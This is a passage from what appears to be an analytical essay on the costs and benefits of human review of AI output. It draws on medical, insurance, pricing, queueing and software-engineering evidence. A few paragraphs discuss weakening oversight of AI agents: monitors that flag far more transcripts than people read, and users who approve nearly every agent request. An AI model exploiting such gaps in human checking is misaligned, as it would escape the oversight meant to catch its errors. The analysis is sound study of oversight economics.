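- In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 alone did well.
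- In the second, physicians with GPT-4 managed patients better than those without it but took longer, and they did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.
- In the third, from 2026, AI improved physicians' diagnoses whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion, but again the combination was not clearly better than the AI alone.

*AI Consilium* also reports that in meta-analyses from 2026, physicians with AI did better on average than physicians without it on several measures of diagnosis. The effects vary widely, and biased studies and selective publication remain a substantial concern. None of this supports assuming that a physician's review adds much to the AI's accuracy. But the physicians in these trials used the AI as an adviser, and a reviewer whose only task is to find errors might do better.

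### A trial that reduced the human check

Breast cancer screening provides unusually good evidence on what happens when people check less. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to AI-supported reading. As *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains, the AI sorted the images by risk. One radiologist read those with low or intermediate risk, two read those with high risk, and the AI also marked suspicious areas for them.

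*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that this reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44.2%, while cancers detected rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. False positives did not increase significantly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which the rise in detection fell just short of statistical significance.

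The trial also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Many of these are cancers that screening missed, which a count of detected cancers leaves out. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio of 0.88 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data fit anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. In this trial, a hospital could save almost half of its radiologists' reading time without a detectable increase in missed cancers.

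The trial changed two things at once, since women in the AI group had fewer readers but those readers had help from AI. It also kept at least one radiologist on every image, so it shows only that the second reader was often dispensable. Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer to testing the removal of all radiologists. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and that AI alone found 2% fewer. Both results met the study's standard for being no worse than double reading. But ScreenTrustCAD compared ways of reading the same women's images, and did not clear any women based on the AI's reading alone.

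### Attention when errors are rare

In Lijo's model, reviewers check less as the AI improves because checking is worth less, and the firm benefits from this reduction. People may also check less because their attention lapses, and then the firm misses errors it would have paid to catch. Research on operators who monitor machines gives reason to expect such lapses. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarizes this research as showing that people detect a smaller fraction of signals when signals are rare and the watch is long, and that they verify less when the machine seldom fails.

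Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this also applies to people who supervise AI agents. Users who must approve one request after another stop reading the requests closely. Over time, they also lose the skill to judge the work because they no longer do it themselves. The position paper draws on earlier studies and doesn't estimate how far catch rates fall. The 97% approval rate among Claude Code users could mean that they judged almost all requests safe or that they had stopped checking them.

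A firm could pay reviewers to stay alert, but this gets more expensive as the AI improves. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox, in research described by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative. Suppose reading a policy carefully takes an underwriter $1 worth of effort and catches half of all errors. If 4% of drafts are faulty, careful reading makes the final policy correct two percentage points more often. The underwriter would need a bonus of at least $50 per correct policy to justify the effort, and the insurer would pay it on nearly every policy. If only 0.4% of drafts are faulty, the bonus must be at least $500. Bastani and Cachon conclude that a firm may rationally rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

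*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proposes solving this by tying pay to audits instead of overall accuracy, so the incentive depends on how often the firm audits, not how often the AI errs. For example, the insurer could slip known errors into 5% of drafts and pay $40 for each one caught. An underwriter who catches half of them earns an average of $1 per policy, however good the AI is. The insurer would have to add that dollar, and the time spent on test drafts, to its review cost.

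### Errors that never come to light

A firm usually learns about an error only if a reviewer catches it or someone complains. Statisticians call this a problem of selective labels, because the outcome is known only for some cases, and those cases are not a random sample. Suppose 40 of the insurer's 1,000 monthly drafts are faulty. Underwriters catch 20, and five of the other 20 later lead to a complaint or a disputed claim. The insurer knows of only 25 errors, so it calculates a catch rate of 20 out of 25, or 80%, when the true rate is 20 out of 40, or 50%.

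This mistake alone does not distort the net review cost. The formula multiplies the error rate by the catch rate, and the wrong figures (2.5% × 80%) give the same product as the right ones (4% × 50%). That product is the 20 errors per 1,000 policies that underwriters catch, which the insurer can count.

The more damaging mistake is overestimating the loss per escaped error. Suppose the five known errors cost $500 each and the other 15 never cost the insurer anything, so that the average loss per escaped error is $125. If the caught errors were no different, they would also have cost $125 on average, and the net review cost would be about $11 per policy instead of $3.55. But if underwriters mostly catch the large errors, as the experts in *EduPanel* did, review would save more than this.

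Rejections create a similar gap. When an underwriter turns a customer away, the insurer never finds out whether that customer would have made a claim, so it can't tell how many of its rejections were mistakes.

The gap widens when people see only cases that software has selected. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) estimates from Anthropic's reports that its monitoring systems flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI agents' work per week and that people review about 50 of these. By this estimate, people review at most about 0.0001% of agents' activity. Because they review only flagged transcripts, the share with problems does not reveal the error rate in the rest.

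Researchers avoid the problem by planting a known number of errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. All seven errors that no system caught were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A test with fewer omissions would have produced higher catch rates. Litvak notes that nobody knows how these planted errors compare with those in real papers, and Lijo warns that planted errors can overstate detection.

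Planted errors are also usually far more common than natural ones. About a quarter of the AI ratings that experts judged in *EduPanel* were deliberately wrong. If people notice fewer errors when errors are rare, their catch rate would be lower in a firm where 1% of outputs are faulty. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most experiments on overseeing AI use artificial tasks and indirect measures, so this problem affects much of the evidence.

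A firm can measure its own catch rate by having an independent expert recheck a random sample of approved and unreviewed outputs. This is slow when errors are rare. By Lijo's calculation, the firm would need 352 error-free drafts in a row to be 95% confident that the AI's error rate is below 0.85%. Until it has done this audit, the firm can run its estimate with several assumed catch rates. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of the US food assistance program, assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors that AI flags, then repeats the calculation with 60% and 100%.

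### Losses that return to the firm

An error can do far more harm than the firm pays for. Suppose an average escaped error does $2,000 of damage, mostly to customers who find out too late that their policy doesn't cover them. The insurer bears only $500 of that, through refunds, legal claims, higher premiums for its own liability insurance and lost customers. Review then saves society as a whole a net $26 per policy but costs the insurer a net $3.55.

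Only the second figure belongs in an estimate of the competitive penalty. A rival without review gains an advantage over the insurer if customers bear the losses from the rival's errors, even if those errors do more harm than review would have cost. With these numbers, review would pay for itself only if the insurer bore about 34% of the damage, instead of 25%. Sometimes the insurer profits from an error, for example when a customer overpays and never notices.

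*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models the whole economy around this gap. A firm automates a task if an AI agent is cheaper than a worker, and has people verify the result if verification costs less than the firm is willing to pay for safety. As computing gets cheaper, agents take over more tasks, but verification does not keep up because it depends on human time and experience. A growing set of tasks is therefore cheap to automate but too expensive to check, which the paper calls the "Runaway Risk Zone".

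In a simplified version of the model, the firm chooses its verification budget B to minimize:

C(B) + ℓ × (1 − τ) × (1 − v(B)) × A

C(B) is what the firm spends on verification, A is the amount of work it gives to agents, and v(B) is the share of that work that people verify. Alignment, τ, measures how closely the agents do what people intended. The key variable is ℓ, the amount the firm pays for each unit of faulty work that nobody verified. It has a similar role to L in the insurer's formula, and 1 − τ is similar to the error rate.

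The firm increases its budget until another dollar of verification saves only a dollar of liability. If ℓ is zero, verification saves the firm nothing, and the best budget is the smallest one possible. Deploying agents without verification is then rational for the firm, however much it harms everyone else. The best budget rises with ℓ and with the amount of work that agents do, and falls as alignment improves. Catalini and colleagues add that one firm's verification also helps others by creating tools, precedents and shared knowledge. Firms don't count these benefits to others when they set their budgets, which is another reason they verify too little.

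Catalini and colleagues expect firms to keep hiring experts to review work where failure is expensive for the firm, as in healthcare, financial services and defense. The pressure to drop review that Kulveit and colleagues describe should therefore be weakest in those industries, and strongest where harm is spread thinly or appears late. Catalini and colleagues do not measure ℓ in any industry, so their model can explain why the penalty would differ between industries but not by how much.

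A manager also cannot compare the paper's cost of verification directly with the insurer's $12. In the model, this cost grows with how long it takes to find out whether a decision was right, because the person who approved it is responsible for it until then. Approving a long-term investment could therefore have a high verification cost even if it took only ten minutes.

The size of ℓ depends partly on the law. *Insuring the Fallback* (2026) cites the European Commission's withdrawal, in October 2025, of a proposed directive on civil liability for AI. If the directive had made it easier for injured customers to win damages, it would have raised ℓ and made caught errors worth more to firms. Requiring firms to insure against AI errors would have a similar effect if insurers charged less to firms that review.

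### Whether customers pay more for a human check

Review could also pay for itself if customers valued it for its own sake. Catalini and colleagues predict that buyers will pay extra for goods with a credible "human-approved" label, because the label is hard to fake and lowers the buyer's risk. The prediction comes from their model and is not an empirical finding.

*Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested a related idea with real money. In three studies with 1,025 participants, people designed simple computer games with the help of an AI coding agent, while an AI designed others on its own. Other participants then stated how much they would pay to play each game. In the first study, they offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human-designed ones. Professionals from creative industries did not outperform the AI either.

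To test whether people value human involvement in itself, Conlon and Schwardmann told some buyers whether a human or an AI had designed each game and left others to guess. If buyers preferred human work, telling them should have narrowed the AI's lead. The lead was 6.8 cents among buyers who weren't told and 6.0 cents among those who were, a difference well within chance. Good guessing and forgetting don't explain the result, because buyers who weren't told could not tell the two kinds of game apart, and those who were told usually remembered.

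A faulty insurance policy can cause a family to lose its house, however, which is far worse than wasting a minute on a dull game. The buyers were also choosing between human and AI designers, not between AI work with and without a human check. Insurance customers might pay for a check because they expect it to prevent errors, even if they don't care who wrote the policy. An insurer could test this by offering some customers a policy with a stated human check and others the same policy without one. If the check were worth $3 to customers, it would make up for the day's delay in the earlier example.

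## From higher cost to higher prices and lost sales

A firm that reviews while its rivals don't can raise its price and lose customers, keep its price and accept a lower margin, or do some of each. Leaving delay aside, the earlier formula for its sales becomes:

percentage change in sales = price elasticity × pass-through × k

As before, k is the net review cost as a percentage of what the product would cost without review. If k is 3%, pass-through is 0.6 and elasticity is −4, sales change by −4 × 0.6 × 3% = −7.2%.

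The formula works only for small cost gaps. The translation agency in the earlier example pays $12 for review on top of $3.50 in other costs, so its k is 343%. With the same pass-through and elasticity, the formula gives a sales loss of 823%, which is impossible. It also assumes that each sale adds to the cost of review, that customers notice no change except the price, and that rivals keep their prices. Pass-through and elasticity must cover the same period, since prices and customers can both take months or years to adjust fully.

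### How much of the cost a firm adds to its price

Suppose the insurer's underwriters catch no errors, so its net review cost is the full $12. In the opening example, the insurer maximized its profit by adding half of that to its price. This is because of the shape of its demand curve, which shows how many policies it would sell at each price. Each $6 increase loses it 50 customers, whatever the starting price. As its customer base shrinks, those 50 become a larger fraction of it, and further increases soon stop raising profit.

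With a different demand curve, the insurer would add a different amount. Weyl and Fabinger (2012), in *Pass-through as an Economic Tool*, derive a formula for a monopolist, which also fits a firm whose rivals keep their prices fixed. If unit cost doesn't depend on volume, it simplifies to:

absolute pass-through = 1 ÷ (1 + s)

The number s describes the curvature of demand. It is 1 if demand is a straight line, and 0 if each extra dollar drives away the same percentage of the remaining customers. If the elasticity is the same at every price, s is −1 ÷ E, where E is the elasticity without its minus sign. Multiplying the result by cost ÷ price, which is 0.8 for the insurer, gives pass-through in percentage terms.

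| How customers respond | Added to the price | Pass-through | Sales penalty | Profit penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each $6 increase loses 50 customers | $6 | 0.4 | 5% | 9.75% |
| Each $6 increase loses about 5% of remaining customers | $12 | 0.8 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Each 1% increase loses about 5% of remaining customers | $15 | 1.0 | 11.6% | 9.4% |

The elasticity at the current price is −5 in all three rows, so an insurer that tested only small price changes could not tell which row applied to it. But the sales penalty more than doubles from the first row to the last. Weyl and Fabinger suggest judging the curvature of demand by how much customers differ in how they value the product. Pass-through tends to be high for niche products that a few people value far more than others do, and low for practical products that save every buyer about the same amount of money.

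As in the opening example, the profit penalty barely depends on how much of the cost the insurer adds to its price. The insurer can therefore estimate this penalty by dividing the $12 cost by its $120 margin. It needs to know its pass-through and elasticity only to estimate lost sales.

### Costs that one firm bears and costs that all firms bear

More competition passes more of a shared cost into the market price, but less of a cost that only one firm bears. In the model with five firms selling an identical product, a cost of $12 per unit that all five bear raises the price by $10 if demand is a straight line. The increase would be $6 with a single firm and the full $12 under perfect competition with constant unit costs. If only one of the five bears the cost, the price rises by $2. That firm can't charge more than its rivals for the same product, so it loses $10 of margin on each unit and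 also sells less.

Even a cost that all firms bear may not reach customers in full. Under perfect competition, Weyl and Fabinger's formula is:

absolute pass-through = 1 ÷ (1 + demand elasticity ÷ supply elasticity)

Both elasticities are absolute values for the whole market. If a 1% price increase reduced the amount customers buy by 0.5% and increased the amount firms are willing to sell by 2%, customers would pay 80% of the cost of compulsory review.

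Most firms sell products that differ somewhat from their competitors', so they can raise their prices alone, but they also watch what competitors charge. *International Shocks, Variable Markups and Domestic Prices* (Amiti, Itskhoki and Konings, 2018) separates the effects of a firm's own costs and its competitors' prices on what Belgian manufacturers charge. Firms in the same industry import materials from different countries and suppliers, so events abroad often raise one firm's costs more than its competitors'. The paper uses these differences to estimate how each firm's prices responded to its own costs.

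A 1% rise in a firm's own cost led it to raise its price by about 0.6% when competitors' prices stayed the same. A 1% rise in competitors' prices led it to raise its price by about 0.4% when its own cost stayed the same. Together, these estimates imply that firms pass on a common cost in full. If every insurer's cost rose by 1%, each would first raise its price by 0.6%. Each would then add another 0.24% in response to its competitors' increases, and so on until prices had risen by 1%. A review gate that raises unit cost by 2.5% would therefore raise prices by 2.5% if every insurer had one. If only one insurer had it, that insurer would raise its price by only 1.5%.

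The averages combine small and large firms, which behaved differently. Small firms passed on their own cost increases in full and did not respond to competitors' prices. Firms with at least 100 employees passed on slightly less than half. If a small and a large insurer both had an elasticity of −5 and faced a 2.5% cost gap, the small one would lose 12.5% of its sales and the large one about 6%, but the large one would lose more of its margin on each remaining policy. These estimates come from factories, and service firms may set prices differently.

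The estimates also help check the assumption that rivals keep their prices fixed. If the insurer accounts for a quarter of the competition a rival faces and raises its price by 1.5%, the rival's average competitor becomes about 0.4% more expensive, and the rival raises its own price by about 0.15%. This shrinks the price gap by only a tenth, so the formula slightly overstates the lost sales, at least until rivals make larger changes to their business.

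### Evidence from the 2025 tariffs

The United States raised its average import tariff from about 3% in January 2025 to about 16% in September, an unusually large change in costs for economists to study. *The Anatomy of Tariff Pass-Through into Consumer Prices* (Amiti, Heise and Weinstein, 2026) found that about 90% of the tariffs were passed through to import prices at the border, but only 26% to the consumer prices of goods over twelve months.

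This does not mean that shops absorbed most of the tariffs, because many consumer goods are made in the United States and about half of a retail price pays for distribution and retailing, which the tariffs did not tax. When tariffs raised pre-retail prices by 10%, retail prices rose by 5.6%, which is close to the full increase in dollars. A manager who used 0.26 as the pass-through in the sales formula would greatly understate how much of a cost increase firms pass on.

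Sellers also raised prices on goods that the tariffs did not cover. Cavallo, Llamas and Vazquez (2026), in *Tracking the Short-Run Price Impact of U.S. Tariffs*, followed daily prices at five large retailers. From March to October 2025, prices rose 6.2% above their earlier trend for imported goods and 3.6% for domestic goods. Prices of domestic products that competed directly with taxed imports rose almost in step with the imports' prices, which the researchers attribute mainly to weaker competition. Amiti, Heise and Weinstein find a smaller role for competition over twelve months. They estimate that more expensive imported materials added over four times as much to consumer prices as domestic firms' higher markups did. Cavallo and colleagues could not measure the cost of materials directly, so their comparison probably overstates competitors' response.

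*The Slow Climb* (Hacıoğlu-Hoke, Malladi and Feler, 2026) found that prices rose gradually over 2025 instead of jumping once. The effects on domestic producers' prices took nine to twelve months to appear in full. A firm that measures the change in its price one quarter after introducing review may see only part of the effect.

Tariffs affect many importers at once, so they are closer to a rule requiring human review than to a single firm's decision to adopt it. For a single firm, the Belgian estimate of 0.6 is a better starting point.

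### How many customers leave

Comparing firms' prices and sales is a poor way to measure elasticity, because a better product can have both a higher price and more customers. Researchers therefore look for price differences unrelated to quality, most reliably by setting prices at random. *Long-Run Price Elasticities of Demand for Credit* (Karlan and Zinman, 2019) reports an experiment in which Mexico's largest microlender offered randomly chosen interest rates in 80 regions for 29 months. The elasticity of the amount borrowed was −1.1 in the first year and −2.9 in the third. Competitors did not cut their rates in response, so the experiment comes close to measuring the elasticity used in the sales formula.

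Where nobody has run an experiment, researchers can follow prices and market shares over time. *Switching gains and health plan price elasticities* (Douven, Katona and colleagues, 2017) does this for Dutch health insurance over 20 years. Until 2005, the price elasticity was between −0.1 and −0.4. In 2006, a reform opened the market to more competition, insurers fought a price war, and 18% of customers switched. The elasticity was −5.7 that year and between −0.9 and −2.2 afterwards.

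The table applies these elasticities to a firm with a 2.5% cost gap and pass-through of 0.6, which raises its price by 1.5%.

| Market | Price elasticity | Sales penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch health plans, 1995–2005 | −0.1 to −0.4 | 0.15% to 0.6% |
| Dutch health plans, 2006 | −5.7 | 8.6% |
| Dutch health plans, 2007–2015 | −0.9 to −2.2 | 1.4% to 3.3% |
| Mexican microloans, first year | −1.1 | 1.7% |
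| Mexican microloans, third year | −2.9 | 4.4% |

A firm loses many more customers from the same cost gap when people are already comparing offers. The Dutch figures also need an adjustment before anyone uses them elsewhere. Since 2006, premiums have covered only half the cost of Dutch health insurance. If an insurer's total cost rose by 1% and it passed on every euro, its premium would rise by 2%, and its customers would respond twice as strongly as the elasticity implies for a 1% premium increase.

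Elasticities for whole markets are much closer to zero. *Price elasticity of demand for voluntary health insurance plans in Colombia* reports that most US estimates for voluntary health insurance fall between −0.2 and −0.7. To turn a market elasticity into a firm's own, an insurer needs its diversion ratio, the fraction of departing customers who buy from a rival. If the insurer raises its price and loses 50 customers, 45 of whom go to rivals, the diversion ratio is 0.9. For similar firms, Weyl and Fabinger's analysis implies:

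firm's elasticity = market elasticity ÷ (1 − diversion ratio)

With a market elasticity of −0.5 and a diversion ratio of 0.9, the firm's elasticity is −5. An insurer that has only a market estimate could therefore estimate its own elasticity by asking departing customers where they are going. It would need a precise diversion ratio, since 0.8 would give an elasticity of −2.5 and 0.95 would give −10.

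A firm's elasticity can also be estimated roughly from its own margin. If the firm charges its most profitable price, its elasticity, ignoring the minus sign, equals its price divided by its margin per unit. For the insurer, that is $600 ÷ $120, or 5. This formula doesn't work for firms that aim for something other than this year's profit. The Dutch insurers of the 1990s, for example, were nonprofits, and with elasticities between −0.1 and −0.4 they could have increased their revenue by charging more.

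There is less evidence on AI services. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on the model marketplace OpenRouter, finds that overall demand responds little to price. Companies with critical tasks pay for expensive models, while hobbyists and some software developers move to cheap ones. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) compares companies that run the same AI models and finds large price differences that are almost unrelated to accuracy. The more expensive providers are usually faster, so customers may be paying for speed. Neither study compares services with and without human review, so they show only that AI services differ enough that some customers don't buy the cheapest.

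### Fixed costs and costs per decision

Some review costs don't depend on how many decisions a firm makes. Suppose the insurer pays $12,000 a month for review software and a compliance manager, instead of $12 per policy for underwriters' time. Selling one more policy doesn't add to this cost, so $600 is still the insurer's most profitable price. It keeps all 1,000 customers and has no sales penalty, but its profit falls by 10%.

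A smaller insurer that sells 100 policies a month at the same margin earns $12,000, and the same fixed cost would take all of it. For an insurer that sells 100,000 policies a month, the cost is 12 cents a policy. Fixed costs therefore put the most pressure on small firms, though prices may not change until some of those firms close.

Only costs that rise with sales belong in k. If half of the insurer's $12 were fixed, its k would fall from 2.5% to 1.25% and its sales penalty from 5% to 2.5%. Savings from caught errors also rise with sales, so review can lower both an insurer's price and its profit. In the earlier example, caught errors saved $9.60 per policy. If review costs $6 per policy plus $6,000 a month, and underwriters wrongly reject nobody, each additional policy costs the insurer $3.60 less than it would without review. The insurer's most profitable response is to cut its price by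 $1.80, which raises its sales by 1.5%. Its profit is still 2% lower than without review, because the $3.60 saved per policy doesn't cover the fixed cost.

An expense that is fixed this month can be variable over a year. A salaried underwriter with free time can review another policy at no extra cost, but once all underwriters are fully busy, more sales require overtime or another hire. A firm with spare reviewers may therefore keep its price at first and raise it later. Firms that set prices by adding a percentage to average cost would raise them immediately, even for a fixed cost.

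### The European test for carbon costs

The European Union faces a similar problem for whole industries. Its emissions trading system requires power plants and factories to hold a permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, but their competitors abroad may not need permits. Officials worry about carbon leakage, which occurs when companies move production to countries with weaker rules. They give free permits to the industries most at risk, so they need a way to identify those industries.

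Under the original test, which the European Commission (2009) describes, an industry qualified if carbon costs were at least 5% of its gross value added and its trade intensity was above 10%. Gross value added is revenue minus what firms buy from other firms. Trade intensity is imports plus exports, divided by the size of the European market. An industry also qualified if either figure alone reached 30%. The current test, which the European Commission's *Carbon leakage* sets out, multiplies trade intensity by emissions per euro of value added. Industries that score above 0.2 qualify, and officials look more closely at those between 0.15 and 0.2. The resulting list covers 63 industries and about 94% of industrial emissions under the system.

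Both versions use trade intensity in place of estimates of pass-through and elasticity, on the reasoning that an industry with many foreign competitors can't raise its prices without losing customers.

A regulator could build a similar test for review by replacing trade intensity with the market share of rivals that don't review. If $400 of the insurer's $600 price goes to claims and outside suppliers, its gross value added is $200 per policy. The cost of review is then 6% of value added, although it is only 2.4% of total cost. Under the original thresholds, the insurer would count as exposed once rivals without review held more than a tenth of the market. The test would help the regulator identify exposed insurers, but it wouldn't estimate how many customers they would lose.

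Later studies suggest that the test flags many firms that would have stayed anyway. *Industry compensation under relocation risk* estimates that free permits overcompensate carbon- and trade-intensive industries by about €6.7 billion a year. Efficient payments would go to firms that would stay only if paid, but high costs and heavy trade do not reliably identify those firms.

Measured losses in competitiveness have also been small. *The joint impact of the European Union emissions trading system* finds that the system cut emissions by about 10% between 2005 and 2012 without harming the economic performance of regulated firms. Mirova's *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* summarizes a study of French manufacturers by Colmer and colleagues, in which regulated firms cut emissions by 14–16% with no detectable fall in output or employment.

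Forecasts were more pessimistic. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviewed 25 modeling studies, which on average predicted that emissions elsewhere would rise by 27 tonnes for every 100 tonnes that regulated firms cut. Studies of observed outcomes have mixed results on whether trade in goods shifted, but some find that companies moved investment out of the EU. A firm can therefore maintain its current sales while building its next factory elsewhere.

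These results are only weak evidence that review costs would be harmless. Exposed industries received most of their permits free, which protected their profits, but no government pays firms for their review costs. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, notes that an EU carbon charge on imports took effect in 2026 and will gradually replace the free permits, so the earlier findings may not hold for the new system either.

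An insurer also faces different competition from a European cement maker. The cement maker competes mostly with firms that bear the same carbon cost, and transport costs partly protect it from the rest. The insurer may compete with a rival in the same city that doesn't use human review, and customers can switch between them in minutes. In one model that Chen and colleagues cite, carbon leakage through lost competitiveness falls from 28% to 3% if China joins the EU's climate effort. The insurer's penalty may likewise depend mainly on whether its closest large rival uses human review.

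Review also differs from carbon permits because the errors it catches can offset part or all of its cost. The carbon studies are therefore most useful as a warning against inferring a large penalty from a high cost share and many unregulated competitors. Those conditions are good reasons to suspect a large penalty, but when researchers measured the losses, they often found none.

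## From minutes of review to the delay a customer sees

The sales formula also includes d, the delay that review adds to the finished product. To estimate it, an insurer has to separate the time an underwriter works on a file, the time the file waits for an underwriter, and the delay to the customer's policy. Suppose a file arrives for review at 10:00, and an underwriter opens it at 14:00 and approves it at 14:12. The underwriter worked for twelve minutes and the file waited for four hours. If the insurer emails all finished policies at 17:00 each day, the customer gets the policy when they would have without review, so the delay is zero. A file that arrived at 13:00 and also waited four hours would miss that day's email, and the delay would be 24 hours.

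### How minutes become hours in a queue

A result called Little's law connects the length of a queue to the time spent in it:

average time in review = average number of files in review ÷ files finished per day

Files in review include those waiting and those an underwriter has open. If the insurer has an average of 60 files in review and its underwriters finish 20 a day, a file spends an average of three days in review. Little's law holds however irregularly files arrive and in whatever order underwriters take them, as long as the backlog isn't steadily growing or shrinking. The insurer can therefore calculate the average time from two counts, without timing any file.

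Predicting how long the queue will be requires a model. In the simplest one, a single reviewer handles files that arrive at random, and most reviews are short but a few are long. The result is:

average time in review = m ÷ (1 − u)

Here m is the average length of a review and u is utilization. If a review takes 4 minutes, a file takes 8 minutes to get through review at 50% utilization and 40 minutes at 90%. All but 4 of those minutes are waiting, which grows with utilization because files arrive in clusters and a busy reviewer is still working through one cluster when the next arrives.

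The exact figures depend on the queueing model. If every review took exactly four minutes, the wait at 90% utilization would fall from 36 minutes to 18. Sharing a queue helps even more. With ten reviewers who are each busy 90% of the time, a file takes about 7 minutes, including the wait, because it waits only when all ten are busy. A large insurer can therefore keep its underwriters busy with little delay, but a small one can't.

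To calculate utilization for this formula, the insurer should divide reviewing time by the time underwriters are available to review, not by all paid time. The underwriters in the earlier example reviewed for 45 minutes of each paid hour. If they spent the other 15 minutes in meetings, they would have no spare time to clear a backlog, and the queue would behave as if utilization were close to 100%.

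If files arrive faster than reviewers can handle them, the formula no longer applies. A reviewer who needs four minutes per file finishes 15 an hour. If 16 arrive each hour, the backlog grows by one file an hour, and after a 40-hour week a new file waits an extra 2 hours and 40 minutes. The firm then has to hire reviewers, hurry them or review less.

### What a shorter wait costs

Spare time shortens the queue, but the firm has to pay for it. The table shows the trade-off for one reviewer who takes four minutes per file and costs $60 an hour, assuming the reviewer does nothing useful between files.

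| Utilization | Labor cost per review | Average time in review |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $8.00 | 8 minutes |
| 80% | $5.00 | 20 minutes |
| 90% | $4.44 | 40 minutes |
| 95% | $4.21 | 80 minutes |

Lowering reviewer utilization from 95% to 90% cuts the delay by 40 minutes and adds 23 cents in labor, while lowering it from 80% to 50% cuts only 12 minutes and adds $3. An estimate that combined the labor cost of busy reviewers with the short delay of idle ones would be unrealistic, because no firm can have both at once.

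If the firm has to compensate customers for their wait with a lower price, the cheapest utilization in this model is:

u = 1 ÷ (1 + √(v ÷ w))

Here v is the value of a minute to the customer, and w is the reviewer's cost per minute, which is $1 in this example. If customers value a minute at 25 cents, the best utilization is 67%, which gives a labor cost of $6 and 12 minutes in review. The insurance customer in the earlier example would accept a day's wait for $3, or about 0.2 cents a minute. The best utilization is then 96%, and the customer values the 92 minutes in review at only 19 cents. For a product like this, queueing during working hours hardly matters, so a delay large enough to lose customers must have another cause.

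### When review adds no delay, and when it adds more than its own length

Most products need several steps, some of which can happen at the same time. The critical path is the longest chain of steps that must happen in order, and it determines when the product is finished. Review delays the customer only if it makes this path longer.

Suppose a policy also needs a property inspection, which takes two days. If an underwriter can review the draft during the inspection, a review that takes one day, including the wait for the underwriter, adds no delay, and a review that takes three days adds one day. If the underwriter needs the inspector's report to start, the three-day review adds three days.

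The delay can therefore change even if the review doesn't. If the insurer replaced the inspector with a drone that delivered its report in an hour, the one-day review would go from adding no delay to adding 23 hours. As AI speeds up the other steps, review is more likely to be the slowest.

Review can also delay a file by much more than the time it takes, for example when files arrive outside office hours. Suppose customers apply at any hour of the week, and underwriters work from 9:00 to 17:00 on weekdays. Even if an underwriter is always free during those hours, the average file waits about 15 hours for the office to open. A rival whose AI system issues policies at any hour avoids this wait.

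Batching has a similar effect. If a committee approves large policies every Tuesday, a file that is ready at a random time waits three and a half days on average, even if the committee spends only five minutes on it.

The delay adds up when an AI agent has to stop for approval several times. Suppose an agent handling an insurance claim needs five approvals, and a person takes 20 minutes to notice each request and one minute to review it. Review then adds 105 minutes to the claim, although the person works for only five. If the agent could request all five approvals at once, review would add 25 minutes.

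The share of time lost to waiting also depends on how long the agent works per turn. According to Anthropic, the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds in early 2026. If a user took three minutes to reply after each turn of that length, the agent would be idle 80% of the time. If each turn lasted 45 minutes, the same reply time would leave it idle 6% of the time.

### A company where the work outgrew the reviewers

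The software company that He and colleagues studied shows how a firm responds when reviewers can't keep up. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company announced a goal of doubling accepted pull requests per engineer within a year.

The researchers used a staggered difference-in-differences design to estimate how much AI raised output. They compared each developer's monthly pull requests before and after the developer started using AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. If a developer went from 20 pull requests a month to 26 while those colleagues went from 20 to 22, the estimated effect would be four more pull requests a month. "Staggered" means that developers started at different times, which helps separate the effect of AI from events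 that affected everyone at once, such as the announcement of the goal.

By this method, output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and by about 46% at the level of use developers had reached by April 2026. The design assumes that without AI, adopters' output would have followed the same path as their colleagues'. Trends before adoption support this assumption, but developers chose when to start and how much to use AI, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

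Company-wide, the number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. In the simple queue, a reviewer who had been busy half the time would now have no time left, and the backlog would grow without limit.

The researchers measured the time from a developer's first saved change to the acceptance of the pull request. For the slowest tenth of accepted pull requests, this time rose through 2025 to at least 66 hours, then fell in early 2026. But reviewers had not caught up. Among pull requests with comments written by a person, the slowest tenth took at least 114 hours at the peak and about 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge.

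The figure for all accepted pull requests fell because a smaller share of them went through this slow queue. The share with written comments from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Combined with the 3.1-fold growth in volume, that decline suggests that the number of commented reviews rose about 1.7-fold, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

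With less human review, reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. Developers who made AI-labeled changes also did not have to fix bugs disproportionately often in the following two weeks. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it doesn't rule out defects that nobody had noticed yet or code that will be harder to maintain.

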